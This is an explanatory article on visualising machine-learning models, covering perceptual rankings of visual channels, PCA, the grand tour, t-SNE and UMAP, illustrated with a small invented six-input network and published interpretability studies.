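# Visual encodings for explaining machine-learning models: projections, similarity layouts, heatmaps, parallel coordinates and node-link diagrams

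## What there is to draw in a model, and what a visual encoding does

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers fitted to example data. A large model holds billions of these numbers. Reading them in a list reveals little, so people who build and study models draw pictures. A visual encoding is the rule that assigns data to the marks in such a picture (points, lines, cells) and to their visible properties, such as position, length and colour.

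Most pictures of models are of five types. A projection is a scatterplot in which each item, described by many numbers, becomes one point. A similarity layout also places items on the plane, but starts from a table of how alike each pair is. A heatmap is a grid or image with cells coloured by value. Parallel coordinates give each variable a vertical axis and each item a line that crosses every axis. A node-link diagram draws a network as dots with lines between them.

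Researchers were drawing neural networks well before the present AI boom. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning*, a survey by Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018), lists a 2005 system that drew neurons as nodes and weights as links. It credits Zeiler and Fergus with making neural network visualization popular in machine learning, through a 2014 method that traced the patterns inside an image classifier back to pixels.

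A page has two dimensions and one layer of a network may have thousands, so all of these pictures leave something out, and the reader usually cannot tell from the picture alone what is missing. This makes it important to consider a picture's faithfulness, the degree to which what it shows is true of the data or the model behind it.

### What a trained network offers

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f:

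activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x's are the outputs of the previous layer, the w's are the weights, and b is a constant that training also sets. An activation is the number that one unit outputs for one input. After training, the weights are fixed, but the activations depend on the input. A drawing of weights therefore describes the model in general, while a drawing of activations describes it only on the chosen inputs and may look different for others.

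The activations of a whole layer for one input form a list, and such a list can serve as an embedding: the numbers by which a model represents a word, an image or some other item. Hohman and colleagues point out what this buys. Each unit becomes a dimension and each item a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are units, so every known method for drawing many-dimensional data becomes available. (Papers often use "embedding" for the resulting two-dimensional picture too, which makes it easy to mistake the picture for the numbers.)

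A feature is a learned unit or direction inside a model that responds to some pattern, such as a curved edge in an image or legal language in a text. A direction is a weighted mix of units, so a feature may be spread across several of them. Statisticians also use "feature" to mean a column of the input data, but "input variable" is a less ambiguous name for that.

An attribution is a number that a method calculates for a part of the input, or for a unit or feature, as its contribution to one output, such as how much a pixel raised the classifier's score for "dog". It depends on the method as well as the model, so it is a less direct reading than an activation. A chart can also show the model's predictions, or the training settings, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (the size of the steps in which training adjusts the weights), together with the accuracy that each training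 run reached.

### A network small enough to check by eye

An invented network is a useful example because the right answer is known in advance. This one has four hidden units, which are units between the input and the output, and the table gives their activations for six inputs. The inputs could be images or sentences, and the example works the same way for either.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output |
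|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | no |
| B | 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| C | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | no |
| D | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes |
| E | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| F | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 | yes |

The output is "yes" when h3 is 1 and "no" when h3 is 0, regardless of the other three units.

The table shows two groups of inputs. A, B and C have a low h1 and a high h2, while D, E and F have the reverse. The units h1 and h2 carry the same information, because h2 = 10 − h1 in every row. The unit h4 doesn't distinguish the two groups, or the "yes" inputs from the "no" inputs, because it takes the values 0, 3 and 6 once in each of these sets.

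### Three shapes of data

Before choosing a visual encoding, somebody has to decide what the items in the data are and how they relate, because the same numbers can describe different things. Munzner's visualisation lecture slides, *Data Abstraction (Ch 2)*, give the example of the sequence 14, 2.6, 30, 30, 15, 100001. It could represent two points far apart in three-dimensional space, or two points close together in the plane, with 15 links between them and a weight of 100001.

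Nearly everything there is to draw in a model has one of three shapes. The simplest is a table with one row per item and one column per variable. The activations above have this shape, as do embeddings, predictions and training settings (one row per training run). Attributions also fit in a table, with one row per word for a text or one row per pixel for an image. Each pixel has a fixed place in the image, which largely determines how to draw its attributions.

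A table of pairwise similarities lists the same items down the side and along the top, and each cell holds a number for how alike two of them are. You can compute one from an ordinary table by choosing a measure of distance, such as the straight-line distance, which here is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in all four activations. Between A and B the differences are 1, 1, 1 and 6, so the distance is √39, or about 6.2. Between C and D they are 6, 6, 1 and 0, so the distance is √73, or about 8.5. The first distance is the largest within any group and the second is the smallest between groups, so the distances preserve the grouping.

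The distances do not show the output rule. The closest pairs are B with C and D with E, each about 3.5 apart, yet the network gives opposite answers within each pair. Each distance combines all four units, and h3 contributes almost nothing because its range is only 1. A reader also cannot tell from a distance which unit caused it.

The remaining shape is a network of nodes and edges. A model's weights form one naturally, with units as nodes and weights as edges. In the six-input example, four edges could run from the hidden units to the output, but only the one from h3 has a nonzero weight. The decision is easiest to see in this shape, but the network doesn't show the two groups, because the weights are the same for all six inputs. A similarity table can also become a network, with an edge between every pair above some cut-off. The finished picture seldom shows the cut-off or the choice of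 distance.

### Marks, channels and how well people read them

Listing the marks and channels of a visual encoding is enough to describe it exactly. Munzner's *Marks & Channels (Ch 5) I* defines marks as basic geometric elements (points, lines and areas, or the lines that connect items) and channels as whatever controls their appearance (position, length, tilt, area, colour, shape). A bar chart encodes a single number per item as the vertical position of a line's end. A scatterplot uses points instead and adds horizontal position. The hue of the points can encode a third variable, and their size a fourth.

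The type of mark limits which visual properties are left to encode data. A point has no inherent size, so its size and shape are both available. A line's length is already in use, but its width can still vary. When cells interlock to fill a region, their size and shape are both already in use, so a heatmap has to show its values with colour.

Munzner gives two tests for choosing a visual channel. The first, expressiveness, is whether the channel matches the type of data. Hue and shape suit categories because they show what kind of thing an item is, while position, length and lightness suit amounts. The second, effectiveness, is how well people read the channel, which experiments have tested.

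Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, proposed the classic ranking of visual encodings by how accurately people extract numbers from them. Position along a common scale ranks first, followed by position along separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle share the next rank, followed by area, then volume and curvature, and finally shading and colour saturation.

They tested only the upper part of this order. In one experiment, 51 people looked at bar charts with two marked bars, or two marked segments of stacked bars, and judged what percentage the smaller was of the larger. People could compare positions when the marked parts shared a baseline. When the parts didn't, people had to compare lengths, and their average errors were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large. The other experiment compared bar charts with pie charts, and errors for angle were almost twice those for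 position. The researchers ranked area and colour low based on older psychophysics and their own reasoning.

*An experiment in graphical perception* later compared six kinds of judgment and found that people judged position best, then length, then angle and slope, and then area. Heer and Bostock (2010), in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*, repeated the bar-chart test with paid workers online and added angles and areas in the same format. Participants did worse with area than with angle, and clearly worse with both than with position, but no worse with angle than with length.

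In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 105 people one mark at a time, with no axes or gridlines, and asked for its value. People were most accurate when reading a point's position from the fixed end of a line. Converted back from the study's logarithmic scale, the typical error was about 11% of the full range for length, 15% for saturation, 19% for area and 21% for luminance (lightness). Random answers would have given about 27%, so people read luminance not much better than by guessing. The comparison is a little unfair to colour, because participants could see the frame around the drawing while judging length but saw the colour scale only before the trials began. Readers of a heatmap with a legend beside it can check the scale as they judge each colour.

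In the same experiment, tilt did as well as position, within the margin the researchers had set, which suggests that the trouble with pie charts comes less from their use of angle than from other features of the pie. The errors for area were largely a consistent bias. By the fitted curve, a square with a quarter of the maximum area looks as if it has 56% of it, much as if people had judged the length of the side instead. A designer can correct for this bias, but no such correction helped with colour.

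The advantage of position depends on a nearby, fixed reference. Lee and colleagues found that people were worse at judging the difference between two positions on parallel lines than at judging a single length, and worse still when the lines didn't start at the same level. Cleveland and McGill had earlier found that accuracy fell as the distance between the marks increased.

Channels on the same mark can interfere with each other. According to Munzner, readers can judge position and hue independently, so the two work well together in the common scatterplot with points coloured by class. But in the 2026 experiment, the accuracy of tilt judgments fell to about the level of guessing when the marks also varied in area.

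The ranking is a limited guide for designers because it describes an average reader. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues collected 130,800 judgments from 109 people and found that bar charts were best overall, but 20 to 25% of the participants consistently did better with some other chart. The ranking also concerns reading off values, which is a small part of what people do with a picture of a model. Reda, Sharma and colleagues (2026) object in *Marks, Channels, and Dead Ends* that such rankings predict poorly how people read whole charts. Even for simple marks, the order depends on the task. Lee and colleagues showed people a display for a tenth of a second and asked whether it contained an odd one out. Area had the highest detection rate, although it is poor for estimating amounts.

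It is still a sensible default to use position for the quantity that readers must compare most precisely, and colour only to separate high from low or one category from another. In the six-input example, h3 takes only two values, so two hues are enough to show it.

### What the picture is meant to explain

People draw models for different purposes, and a picture that works for one can be useless for another. A picture may show the structure of the data, including which inputs resemble each other and whether they form groups. It may show the model's internals, which are what the units and features respond to and how they connect. Or it may show the model's behaviour, which is the outputs it gives for different inputs. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) use finer categories, with separate ones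 for the analysis set-up, the learning process and the quality of the model. They find that most earlier surveys concentrate on explaining predictions.

Treating evidence about one target as evidence about another leads to mistakes. The groups A, B, C and D, E, F exist in the hidden layer, but the network does not use them to decide. Their presence there also does not show whether the raw inputs fall into the same groups.

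A separate distinction is between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model. The network answered "yes" to B because h3 was 1, but B alone cannot establish the rule for the whole model. B's h4 was 0, so "yes whenever h4 is 0" would fit it just as well. E rules that out because its h4 was also 0 and the network answered "no".

Single cases are still a good source of ideas. Hohman and colleagues describe a model that predicted population from satellite images. Its developers mapped the places where its errors were largest, which included an army base, a national laboratory and Walt Disney World. All three are full of buildings and activity but have no registered residents. The errors suggest that the model had learned to treat signs of human activity as evidence of homes. Confirming this would require checking many more places, including ones where the model was right.

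A good picture of the six-input example should show the two groups, the mirroring of h1 by h2, and the decision's dependence on h3 alone. That dependence is by far the hardest to show. The values of h1 and h2 span a range of ten and those of h3 a range of one, so an encoding that gives each variable space in proportion to its spread will make the groups obvious and hide h3. Two of the three inputs in one group also get a "yes" and two of the three in the other get a "no", so a reader could mistake the groups for the decision.

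## Linear projections: scatterplots from principal component analysis

A linear projection is a scatterplot whose two axes are fixed weighted sums of the original variables. If X is a table with one row per item and one column per variable, and A is a table of weights with one row per variable and two columns, the positions of the points are

Y = XA

The two columns of A have length 1 and are at right angles, so the plot is like a flat shadow that the cloud of points casts in one direction. Plotting h1 against h3 in the six-input example is a linear projection with all the weight on h1 for one axis and on h3 for the other. Changing the weights gives a different view of the same data.

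The projection applies the same weights to every item, which limits how much the plot can mislead. An item halfway between two others in the data is also halfway between them in the plot. The projection never increases distances, so two items are at least as far apart in the data as they are in the plot. It can shrink distances, however, so items that coincide in the plot may still differ greatly in a direction that the plot leaves out.

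### How PCA chooses the axes

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses the view in which the points are most spread out. Its measure of spread is the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The calculation has four steps:

1. Centre the table by subtracting each column's mean from that column.
2. Form the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / n, where n is the number of items. Its diagonal holds the variance of each variable. The other cells hold the covariances, which are positive for two variables that rise together and negative for two that move in opposite directions.
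3. Find the direction with the largest variance, and then the direction with the largest variance among those at right angles to it.
4. Compute each item's position along the two directions (its scores) and plot them.

The third step has an exact solution. Let w be a list of weights with length 1. The scores Xw then have variance wᵀCw. To maximise this while keeping wᵀw = 1, set the derivative of wᵀCw − λ(wᵀw − 1) to zero, which gives

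Cw = λw

The solutions are the eigenvectors of C, the directions that C stretches or shrinks without turning. The variance along such a direction is wᵀCw = λ, so the best first axis is the eigenvector with the largest λ, and the second is the one with the next largest. Statisticians call these directions principal components, or PC1, PC2 and so on. Dividing a component's λ by the sum of all the λs gives its share of the total variance, usually called its explained variance.

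The entries of w are called loadings, though some textbooks multiply them by √λ first. If h1 has a loading of 0.7 on the horizontal axis, raising h1 by 1 moves a point 0.7 to the right, whatever the values of the other units. The axes of a PCA plot can therefore be interpreted, unlike those of t-SNE and UMAP, the neighbour-preserving methods of the next section. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a mirror image of the plot is equally correct.

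Readable axes are useful in any linear projection, including one set up by hand. In *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*, Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) plotted the output layer of a network that classifies pictures of clothing. They put a handle for each class where an input would land if the network were 100% confident in that class. An input split evenly between two classes lands midway between their handles. Sandals, sneakers and ankle boots formed a triangle with most of the points near its edges, so the network usually confused two of the three classes at a time. The points for pullovers, coats and shirts also filled the inside of their triangle, because the network confused all three at once.

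### The six inputs in two components

In the six-input example, the column means are 5, 5, 0.5 and 3. After centring, the covariance matrix is:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 16.67 | −16.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| h2 | −16.67 | 16.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| h3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.25 | 0 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The first component has loadings of 0.71 on h1, −0.71 on h2, 0.03 on h3 and 0 on h4. Its variance is about 33.4, or 84.3% of the total. The second component, with a variance of 6.0, is h4 alone because h4 has no covariance with the other units. The third is almost entirely h3 and has a variance of 0.22. The fourth has zero variance because h1 and h2 always add up to 10. A plot of the first two components therefore keeps 99.4% of the variance.

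| Input | PC1 (horizontal) | PC2 (vertical) | PC3 (not drawn) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −7.08 | 3 | −0.30 | no |
| B | −5.64 | −3 | 0.66 | yes |
| C | −4.26 | 0 | −0.38 | no |
| D | 4.26 | 0 | 0.38 | yes |
| E | 5.64 | −3 | −0.66 | no |
| F | 7.08 | 3 | 0.30 | yes |

The plot clearly shows two groups, with A, B and C on the left, D, E and F on the right, and a gap of 8.5 between them. If the loadings appear beside the plot, readers can also see that h1 and h2 mirror each other, because their loadings on the horizontal axis are equal and opposite.

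The plot does not show the model's decision. The line from A to E, which are both "no", crosses the line from B to F, which are both "yes", near the middle of the plot, so no straight line can separate the "no" inputs from the "yes" inputs. Colouring the points by output would show that the answers are mixed, but not what separates them. The third component, which has 0.6% of the variance, does separate them, since every "yes" is positive on it and every "no" is negative.

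A common remedy for unequal ranges is to standardise the columns by dividing each by its standard deviation (the square root of its variance), which gives every unit a variance of 1. The component variances become about 2.18, 1.00 and 0.82. The unit h3 now has a loading of 0.36 on the first axis. The third component's share of the variance rises from 0.6% to 20.5%, but it still ranks third, and the lines from A to E and from B to F still cross. The first component has the largest variance because h1 and h2 carry the same information and their variances add up. Standardising removes differences of scale between units, but a pattern that many units repeat still counts once for each of them.

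### Variance is not importance

PCA uses only the activations, so the plot doesn't depend on what the rest of the network does with them. Here, the next layer multiplies h3 by a large weight and h1 by zero, but swapping these weights would not change the plot.

Trained networks show the same mismatch. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same inputs, where one answer followed a simple linear rule and the other a complicated one. The network answered both questions correctly on every held-out test input. But in the last layer before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. In a plot of the top components, the points clustered clearly by the easy answer but showed no obvious pattern for the hard one.

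This happens partly because networks tend to learn simple features first, and the features learned first take up more of the variance. The gap narrowed when the researchers trained the network on the hard task first. An earlier paper on these experiments, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), warns that the problem extends beyond PCA. Some interpretability tools train a second network to reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error, which also favors high-variance features.

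A high percentage of explained variance is evidence that the plot accurately represents the spread of the activations, but testing whether the model uses what the plot shows requires changing the activations and observing the output.

### PCA inside language models

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran such a test in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), which studies how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has to compute how many characters each line already contains. For each character position from 1 to 150, the researchers averaged the activations in an early layer over all tokens at that position in a line. They then applied PCA to the 150 averages. Six components kept 95% of the variance, and in the first three the averages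 formed a twisting curve like a helix, with neighbouring counts next to each other.

They then tested whether the model uses this curve. Erasing the part of the activations along the top components made the model's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. In a more precise test, they took a 42-character line and replaced its activations with the average activations for other character counts. This changed the model's prediction about the line break, even when they replaced only the six dimensions of the plot. These results are much stronger evidence that the model uses the curve than the curve itself or the 95% figure.

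PCA also gave a clear view of the model's final decision about whether to break the line. The researchers averaged activations near the end of the model by the number of characters left in the line and by the length of the next word. The two counts varied along perpendicular directions, and a plane in three components separated the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real text, this plane predicted line breaks with a score of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. PCA could show the decision here, unlike in the six-input example, because the researchers had averaged by the two quantities on which it depends, so most of the remaining variance came from them.

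A follow-up paper, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), found a similar helix in another model, Meta's open Llama-3.1-8B, with 96.8% of the variance of the averages in three components. Erasing those three dimensions made the line breaks much worse, while erasing three random dimensions made almost no difference. The unmodified model placed line breaks an average of 13.5 characters from the correct position. Ordinary further training cut this error to 4.6, and training that only pushed the activations towards a perfect helix cut it to 7.3. But when the researchers copied just the improved helix from either trained model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9. Accurate line breaking requires the information in those three dimensions, but most of the improvement depended on changes outside them, which a plot of the helix cannot show.

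The percentages in these studies describe averages over many texts. Averaging removes most of the variation between texts with the same count, so a few components can easily account for the rest. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open language models to play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. Between 4 and 19 components, depending on the model, were enough to explain 70% of the variance among these averages. In ordinary chat responses, the components of this role space explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

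That study also shows how to interpret an axis when the loadings don't help. A component in a large model has loadings on thousands of units, few of which have a known meaning, so Lu and colleagues looked at which roles were at each end. The first component ran from bards and ghosts to reviewers and consultants, with the model's default assistant character almost at the consultants' end. They interpreted the axis as a measure of closeness to the default assistant. To test this interpretation, they computed the direction from the average role to the default assistant, which was similar to the first component, and added it to the activations or subtracted it from them. Subtracting it made the models more willing to adopt another identity completely.

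They recommend this computed direction over the first component for other models, because the largest variance in those models may not relate to the assistant. The later components were harder to interpret. The third differed between models, and the researchers put question marks after their labels for it.

### Smooth curves that need no explanation

PCA can produce an elegant curve from pure noise, most clearly from a random walk, a path in which each step goes in a random direction regardless of earlier steps. This matters for plots of training, where each point is the full list of a network's weights at one moment and the path shows how they changed.

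Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk with far more dimensions than steps. In the limit of a long walk, component k has a share of

6 / (π²k²)

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component and 15% for the second, although the walk has no preferred direction at all. The position along component k after t of n steps is proportional to cos(πkt/n). A plot of any two components is therefore a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point traces when it swings horizontally and vertically at different rates. For the first two components it is a parabola.

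This happens because random steps in a space with very many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other. The squared distance between two points on the walk then depends only on the number of steps between them, so all such walks have nearly the same shape. The start and end are furthest apart, so the first component is the slow drift from one to the other, and the remaining components are faster waves.

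The researchers compared this with the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. The curves from the middle of training strongly resembled those of a random walk, but the first component had a larger share of the variance, especially late in training. This would happen if the weights were also drifting steadily in one direction. A parabola in such a plot is therefore not evidence of a turning point in what the network was learning.

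In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used PCA to plot how the outputs of small transformers changed during training. Two components kept 27.5% of the variance. Some of the paths bent towards a general method of solving the task before turning to one that relied on memorised cases. The researchers warned that PCA can create such bends by itself, but they accepted these because the error on new tasks, measured separately, was lowest at about the same moments.

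Another check is to compare each path with a random walk. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a study of compressing text for language models, built these walks by shuffling the step lengths of each real path and giving each step a random direction. In the smaller models, the real paths needed 82% to 89% as many components as the random walks to reach 99% of the variance, so most of their apparent simplicity also appeared in the random walks. In the largest model, the real path spanned more dimensions than the random walk.

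Similar mathematics applies to ordered words. In PCA plots of many language models, the months form a circle and the years form a rippling curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in simple word-embedding models, such shapes follow from how often words occur together. If that frequency depends only on the time between two months or two years, each component is a wave along the sequence, and plotting any two components against each other again gives a Lissajous curve. The circle of months still appeared when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months. These curves reflect something real, since the model has picked up the order of the months from its training text. But they don't establish that the model calculates with the circle, which is why the erasing and swapping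 experiments in the character-counting studies are important.

### The grand tour

PCA shows only one view of the data, and a natural remedy is to show many. In 1985 the mathematician Daniel Asimov proposed the grand tour, an animation in which the weights A change smoothly from one random linear projection to the next, so that the points seem to rotate on the screen. Given enough time, it comes close to every possible view.

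Li and colleagues used it on the output layer of a network that was learning to recognise handwritten digits. PCA worked poorly there because the ten classes had similar variances and the first two components were hardly better than the third. With a linear projection, Li and colleagues could keep the view fixed during training, so any movement on the screen came from changes in the network. The points for the digit 1 moved to their own corner only in the 14th pass through the training data, and those for 7 only in the 21st.

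In the six-input example, the tour will eventually reach a view with h3 along one direction, in which a straight line separates "yes" from "no". This view is easy to miss because the answers mix again if the direction tilts more than about 5 degrees from h3 towards the difference between h1 and h2. Standardising the columns did not fix the PCA plot, but it helps a great deal here because the direction can then tilt by at least 30 degrees without mixing the answers.

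The number of different views grows very quickly as variables are added. *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour* (2021) notes that a grand tour can take a long time to come close to all of them. People therefore often reduce the data with PCA first, as *Casting Multiple Shadows* (2020) describes. This can discard the structure that the tour was meant to find. Reducing the six-input example to two components would remove nearly all trace of h3 before the tour began.

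Other tours are faster but less complete. A guided tour moves towards views that score well on some measure of interest, such as how clearly the points form clusters. A manual tour lets the viewer drag a variable's axis and watch the points move. A "little" tour steps through pairs of neighbouring components, and in the six-input example it would separate the answers at its second stop, PC2 against PC3. *dtour* (2026), a browser-based tool, combines several of these modes and runs smoothly with 5 million points on a laptop.

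Looking at more views also increases the chance of finding a misleading pattern. When a layer has at least as many units as the plot has inputs, some linear projection will almost always separate any two sets of inputs, even sets chosen at random. A separation found after a long search needs to be tested on inputs that weren't used to find it.

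## Neighbour-preserving projections: t-SNE and UMAP

A neighbour-preserving projection places each item close to the items it most resembles and preserves longer distances less accurately. PCA has nearly the opposite priority, since the most distant items contribute most to the variance. The two usual methods are t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection). Both start from an initial arrangement of points and move them step by step until further small moves no longer improve the match between neighbours in the plot and neighbours in the data. Neither has a formula for turning an item's variables into a position, so the axes have no meaning and no loadings. Rotating the plot by any angle gives an equally good one.

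### How t-SNE arranges the points

Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, begin by turning distances into probabilities. For each item i, they calculate the probability that i would pick item j as its neighbour:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between i and j in the data, the sum runs over all items k other than i, and σᵢ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Suppose there are only two other items, at squared distances 1 and 4 from i. With σᵢ = 1, the exponentials are 0.61 and 0.14, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18.

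The user controls σᵢ indirectly by setting the perplexity, which is 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i) is the entropy of item i's probabilities. Perplexity measures the effective number of neighbours. If an item's probability is divided equally among 30 others, its perplexity is 30, and if it is split 0.82 and 0.18 between two others, its perplexity is 1.6. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. For each item, the algorithm searches for the σᵢ that gives the chosen perplexity, so σᵢ is small in dense regions and large in sparse ones. An isolated item therefore has the same effective number of neighbours as an item in a dense region.

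t-SNE averages the two directions to get one number per pair, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of items. Dividing by n makes these numbers add up to 1 over all ordered pairs.

The plot needs similarities too. If yᵢ is the position of item i on the page, they are

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The curve 1/(1 + distance²) has a heavy tail: it falls slowly at long distances. t-SNE's predecessor, SNE, used exp(−distance²) instead and suffered from what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Eleven points can all be equally far from each other in ten dimensions, but only three can in a plane. A plane also has too little room for all the items at a moderate distance from a given item, so they have to be placed too far away. In SNE, each of these items then pulled weakly inwards, and the combined pull drew the points together in the middle.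 The heavy tail lets moderately different items lie much further apart. SNE's curve falls to 1% of its peak at a distance of 2.1, and t-SNE's at 9.9. This opens clear gaps between groups, but the width of a gap depends partly on the choice of curve.

The algorithm then moves the points to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the q's differ from the p's:

C = Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

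Close neighbours that end up far apart have a large p and a small q, which costs a lot. Unrelated items that end up side by side cost little. They only take up some of the total similarity, which must add up to 1, and so leave less for the real neighbours. The derivative of C shows how to move each point:

∂C/∂yᵢ = 4 Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ − qᵢⱼ)(yᵢ − yⱼ) / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)

This works like a set of springs. A pair attracts when its p is larger than its q and repels when it is smaller.

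The points start as a tiny random cloud. For the first 50 of 1,000 steps, van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied every p by 4, which is called early exaggeration. The q's still add up to 1, so nearly all of them are too small to match the p's, and the strongest similarities dominate. Groups contract into tight clumps, and the empty space between them lets whole groups move past each other before the layout settles.

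t-SNE's plot of 6,000 images of handwritten digits separated the ten digits almost perfectly, although the algorithm never had the labels. Another version also used the other 54,000 images to compute the similarities. Guessing each digit from its nearest neighbour in that plot was wrong 5.13% of the time, compared with 5.75% using the original 784 pixels.

### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but the computation consists of building a weighted network and then drawing it. They find the k nearest neighbours of each item and give all other pairs no weight. If ρᵢ is the distance from item i to its nearest neighbour, the edge from i to a neighbour j has the weight

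w(i→j) = exp(−(dᵢⱼ − ρᵢ) / σᵢ)

with σᵢ chosen so that the k weights add up to log₂ k. Subtracting ρᵢ gives the nearest neighbour a weight of 1, however far away it is. Two items may give each other different weights, a and b, which UMAP merges into a + b − ab. This is the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. *Probabilistic Foundations of Fuzzy Simplicial Sets for Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) makes this reading exact: the weight is the chance of observing the edge when each item draws its own distance scale at random from an exponential distribution.

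In the plot, a pair at distance d has the weight v = 1/(1 + a·d²ᵇ), another heavy-tailed curve. The constants a and b here depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly points can pack together. McInnes and colleagues regard it as a matter of appearance. The quantity to minimise is a cross-entropy over all pairs:

Σ [ w log(w/v) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − v)) ]

The first term penalises neighbours that are far apart in the plot, much as in t-SNE. The second penalises unconnected items that are close together, which t-SNE discourages only through the fixed total of the q's. UMAP is faster because it has no such total to recompute at every step. On 70,000 digit images it took 87 seconds, compared with 1,450 for one t-SNE program and 292 for a faster one. UMAP also usually starts from a rough layout calculated from the network, whereas the original t-SNE starts from a random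 one.

However, the software doesn't quite minimise this formula, because it saves time by applying the repulsion only to a few randomly chosen items after each attraction. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) shows that this preserves the attraction on average but drastically reduces the repulsion. By the estimate in *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022), only about m·log(k)/n of the repulsion remains, where m is the number of random items per attraction, k the number of neighbours and n the total number of items. With 10,000 items, 15 neighbours and m = 5, that is about 0.2%. Restoring the full repulsion made the plots worse, so the shortcut is part of why UMAP works. But it also means that the weights in the plot don't reproduce those in the network, even when the optimisation goes well.

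### The six inputs again

With a perplexity of 2, t-SNE gives input A in the six-input example a 0.67 probability of picking C as its neighbour, 0.31 for B, and 0.01 for D, E and F combined. For each of the six inputs, at least 97% of the probability falls within its own group, so the similarities strongly favour a plot with two groups of three.

UMAP with k = 3 gives A's edges to C, B and D the weights 1, 0.50 and 0.08. The edge to D exists only because A's own group has just two other members, so its third neighbour has to come from the other group. (McInnes and colleagues advise care with fewer than 500 items, so these weights only illustrate the calculation.)

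Both methods can show the groups, but neither shows that h2 mirrors h1, because neither produces loadings. The decision is even less visible than in the PCA plot, which had a third component to inspect. Both methods work from distances, to which h3 contributes little, so t-SNE attracts B to C and D to E most strongly, even though the outputs within each pair are opposite.

The share of A's probability assigned to the other group rises with the perplexity, from 1% at a perplexity of 2 to 28% at 4 and 60% at 5. The maximum for six items is 5, where each item has five equally weighted neighbours. At that perplexity, any six inputs would give t-SNE the same similarities, and the groups would disappear.

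### Clusters in the plot and clusters in the data

t-SNE does come with a guarantee. Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that if the data consist of round, sufficiently well-separated clusters, t-SNE shows them as separate clusters. The condition is strict. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE failed to show after reasonable tuning, and these datasets did not meet it.

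People usually need to make the reverse inference, from clusters in the plot to clusters in the data. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, showed that one cannot tell from the plot how strong the clusters in the data are. They measured strength with the silhouette score. For one item, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The item's score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, and the dataset's score is the average over all items. It is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 for clusters that are barely separate.

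They prove that for any dataset divided into clusters and any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with a silhouette score ε times as high and exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Even a plot with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

The formula for the neighbour probabilities explains why. In the earlier example, squared distances of 1 and 4 gave probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Adding 100 to both squared distances changes the exponentials to e⁻⁵⁰·⁵ and e⁻⁵². Both shrink by a factor of e⁻⁵⁰, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities stay the same. But the distances change from 1 and 2 to 10.05 and 10.20, so the farther item, which was twice as far away as the nearer one, is now only 1.5% farther away.

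If the same positive number is added to every squared distance between n points, there is always a set of n points with the new distances, in at most n − 1 dimensions. In the six-input example, the distances run from 3.5 to 14.2 and the silhouette score of the two groups is 0.61. Adding 1,000 to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE plot exactly the same, even though the distances now all lie between 31.8 and 34.7, the score falls to 0.05, and the dataset needs five hidden units instead of four.

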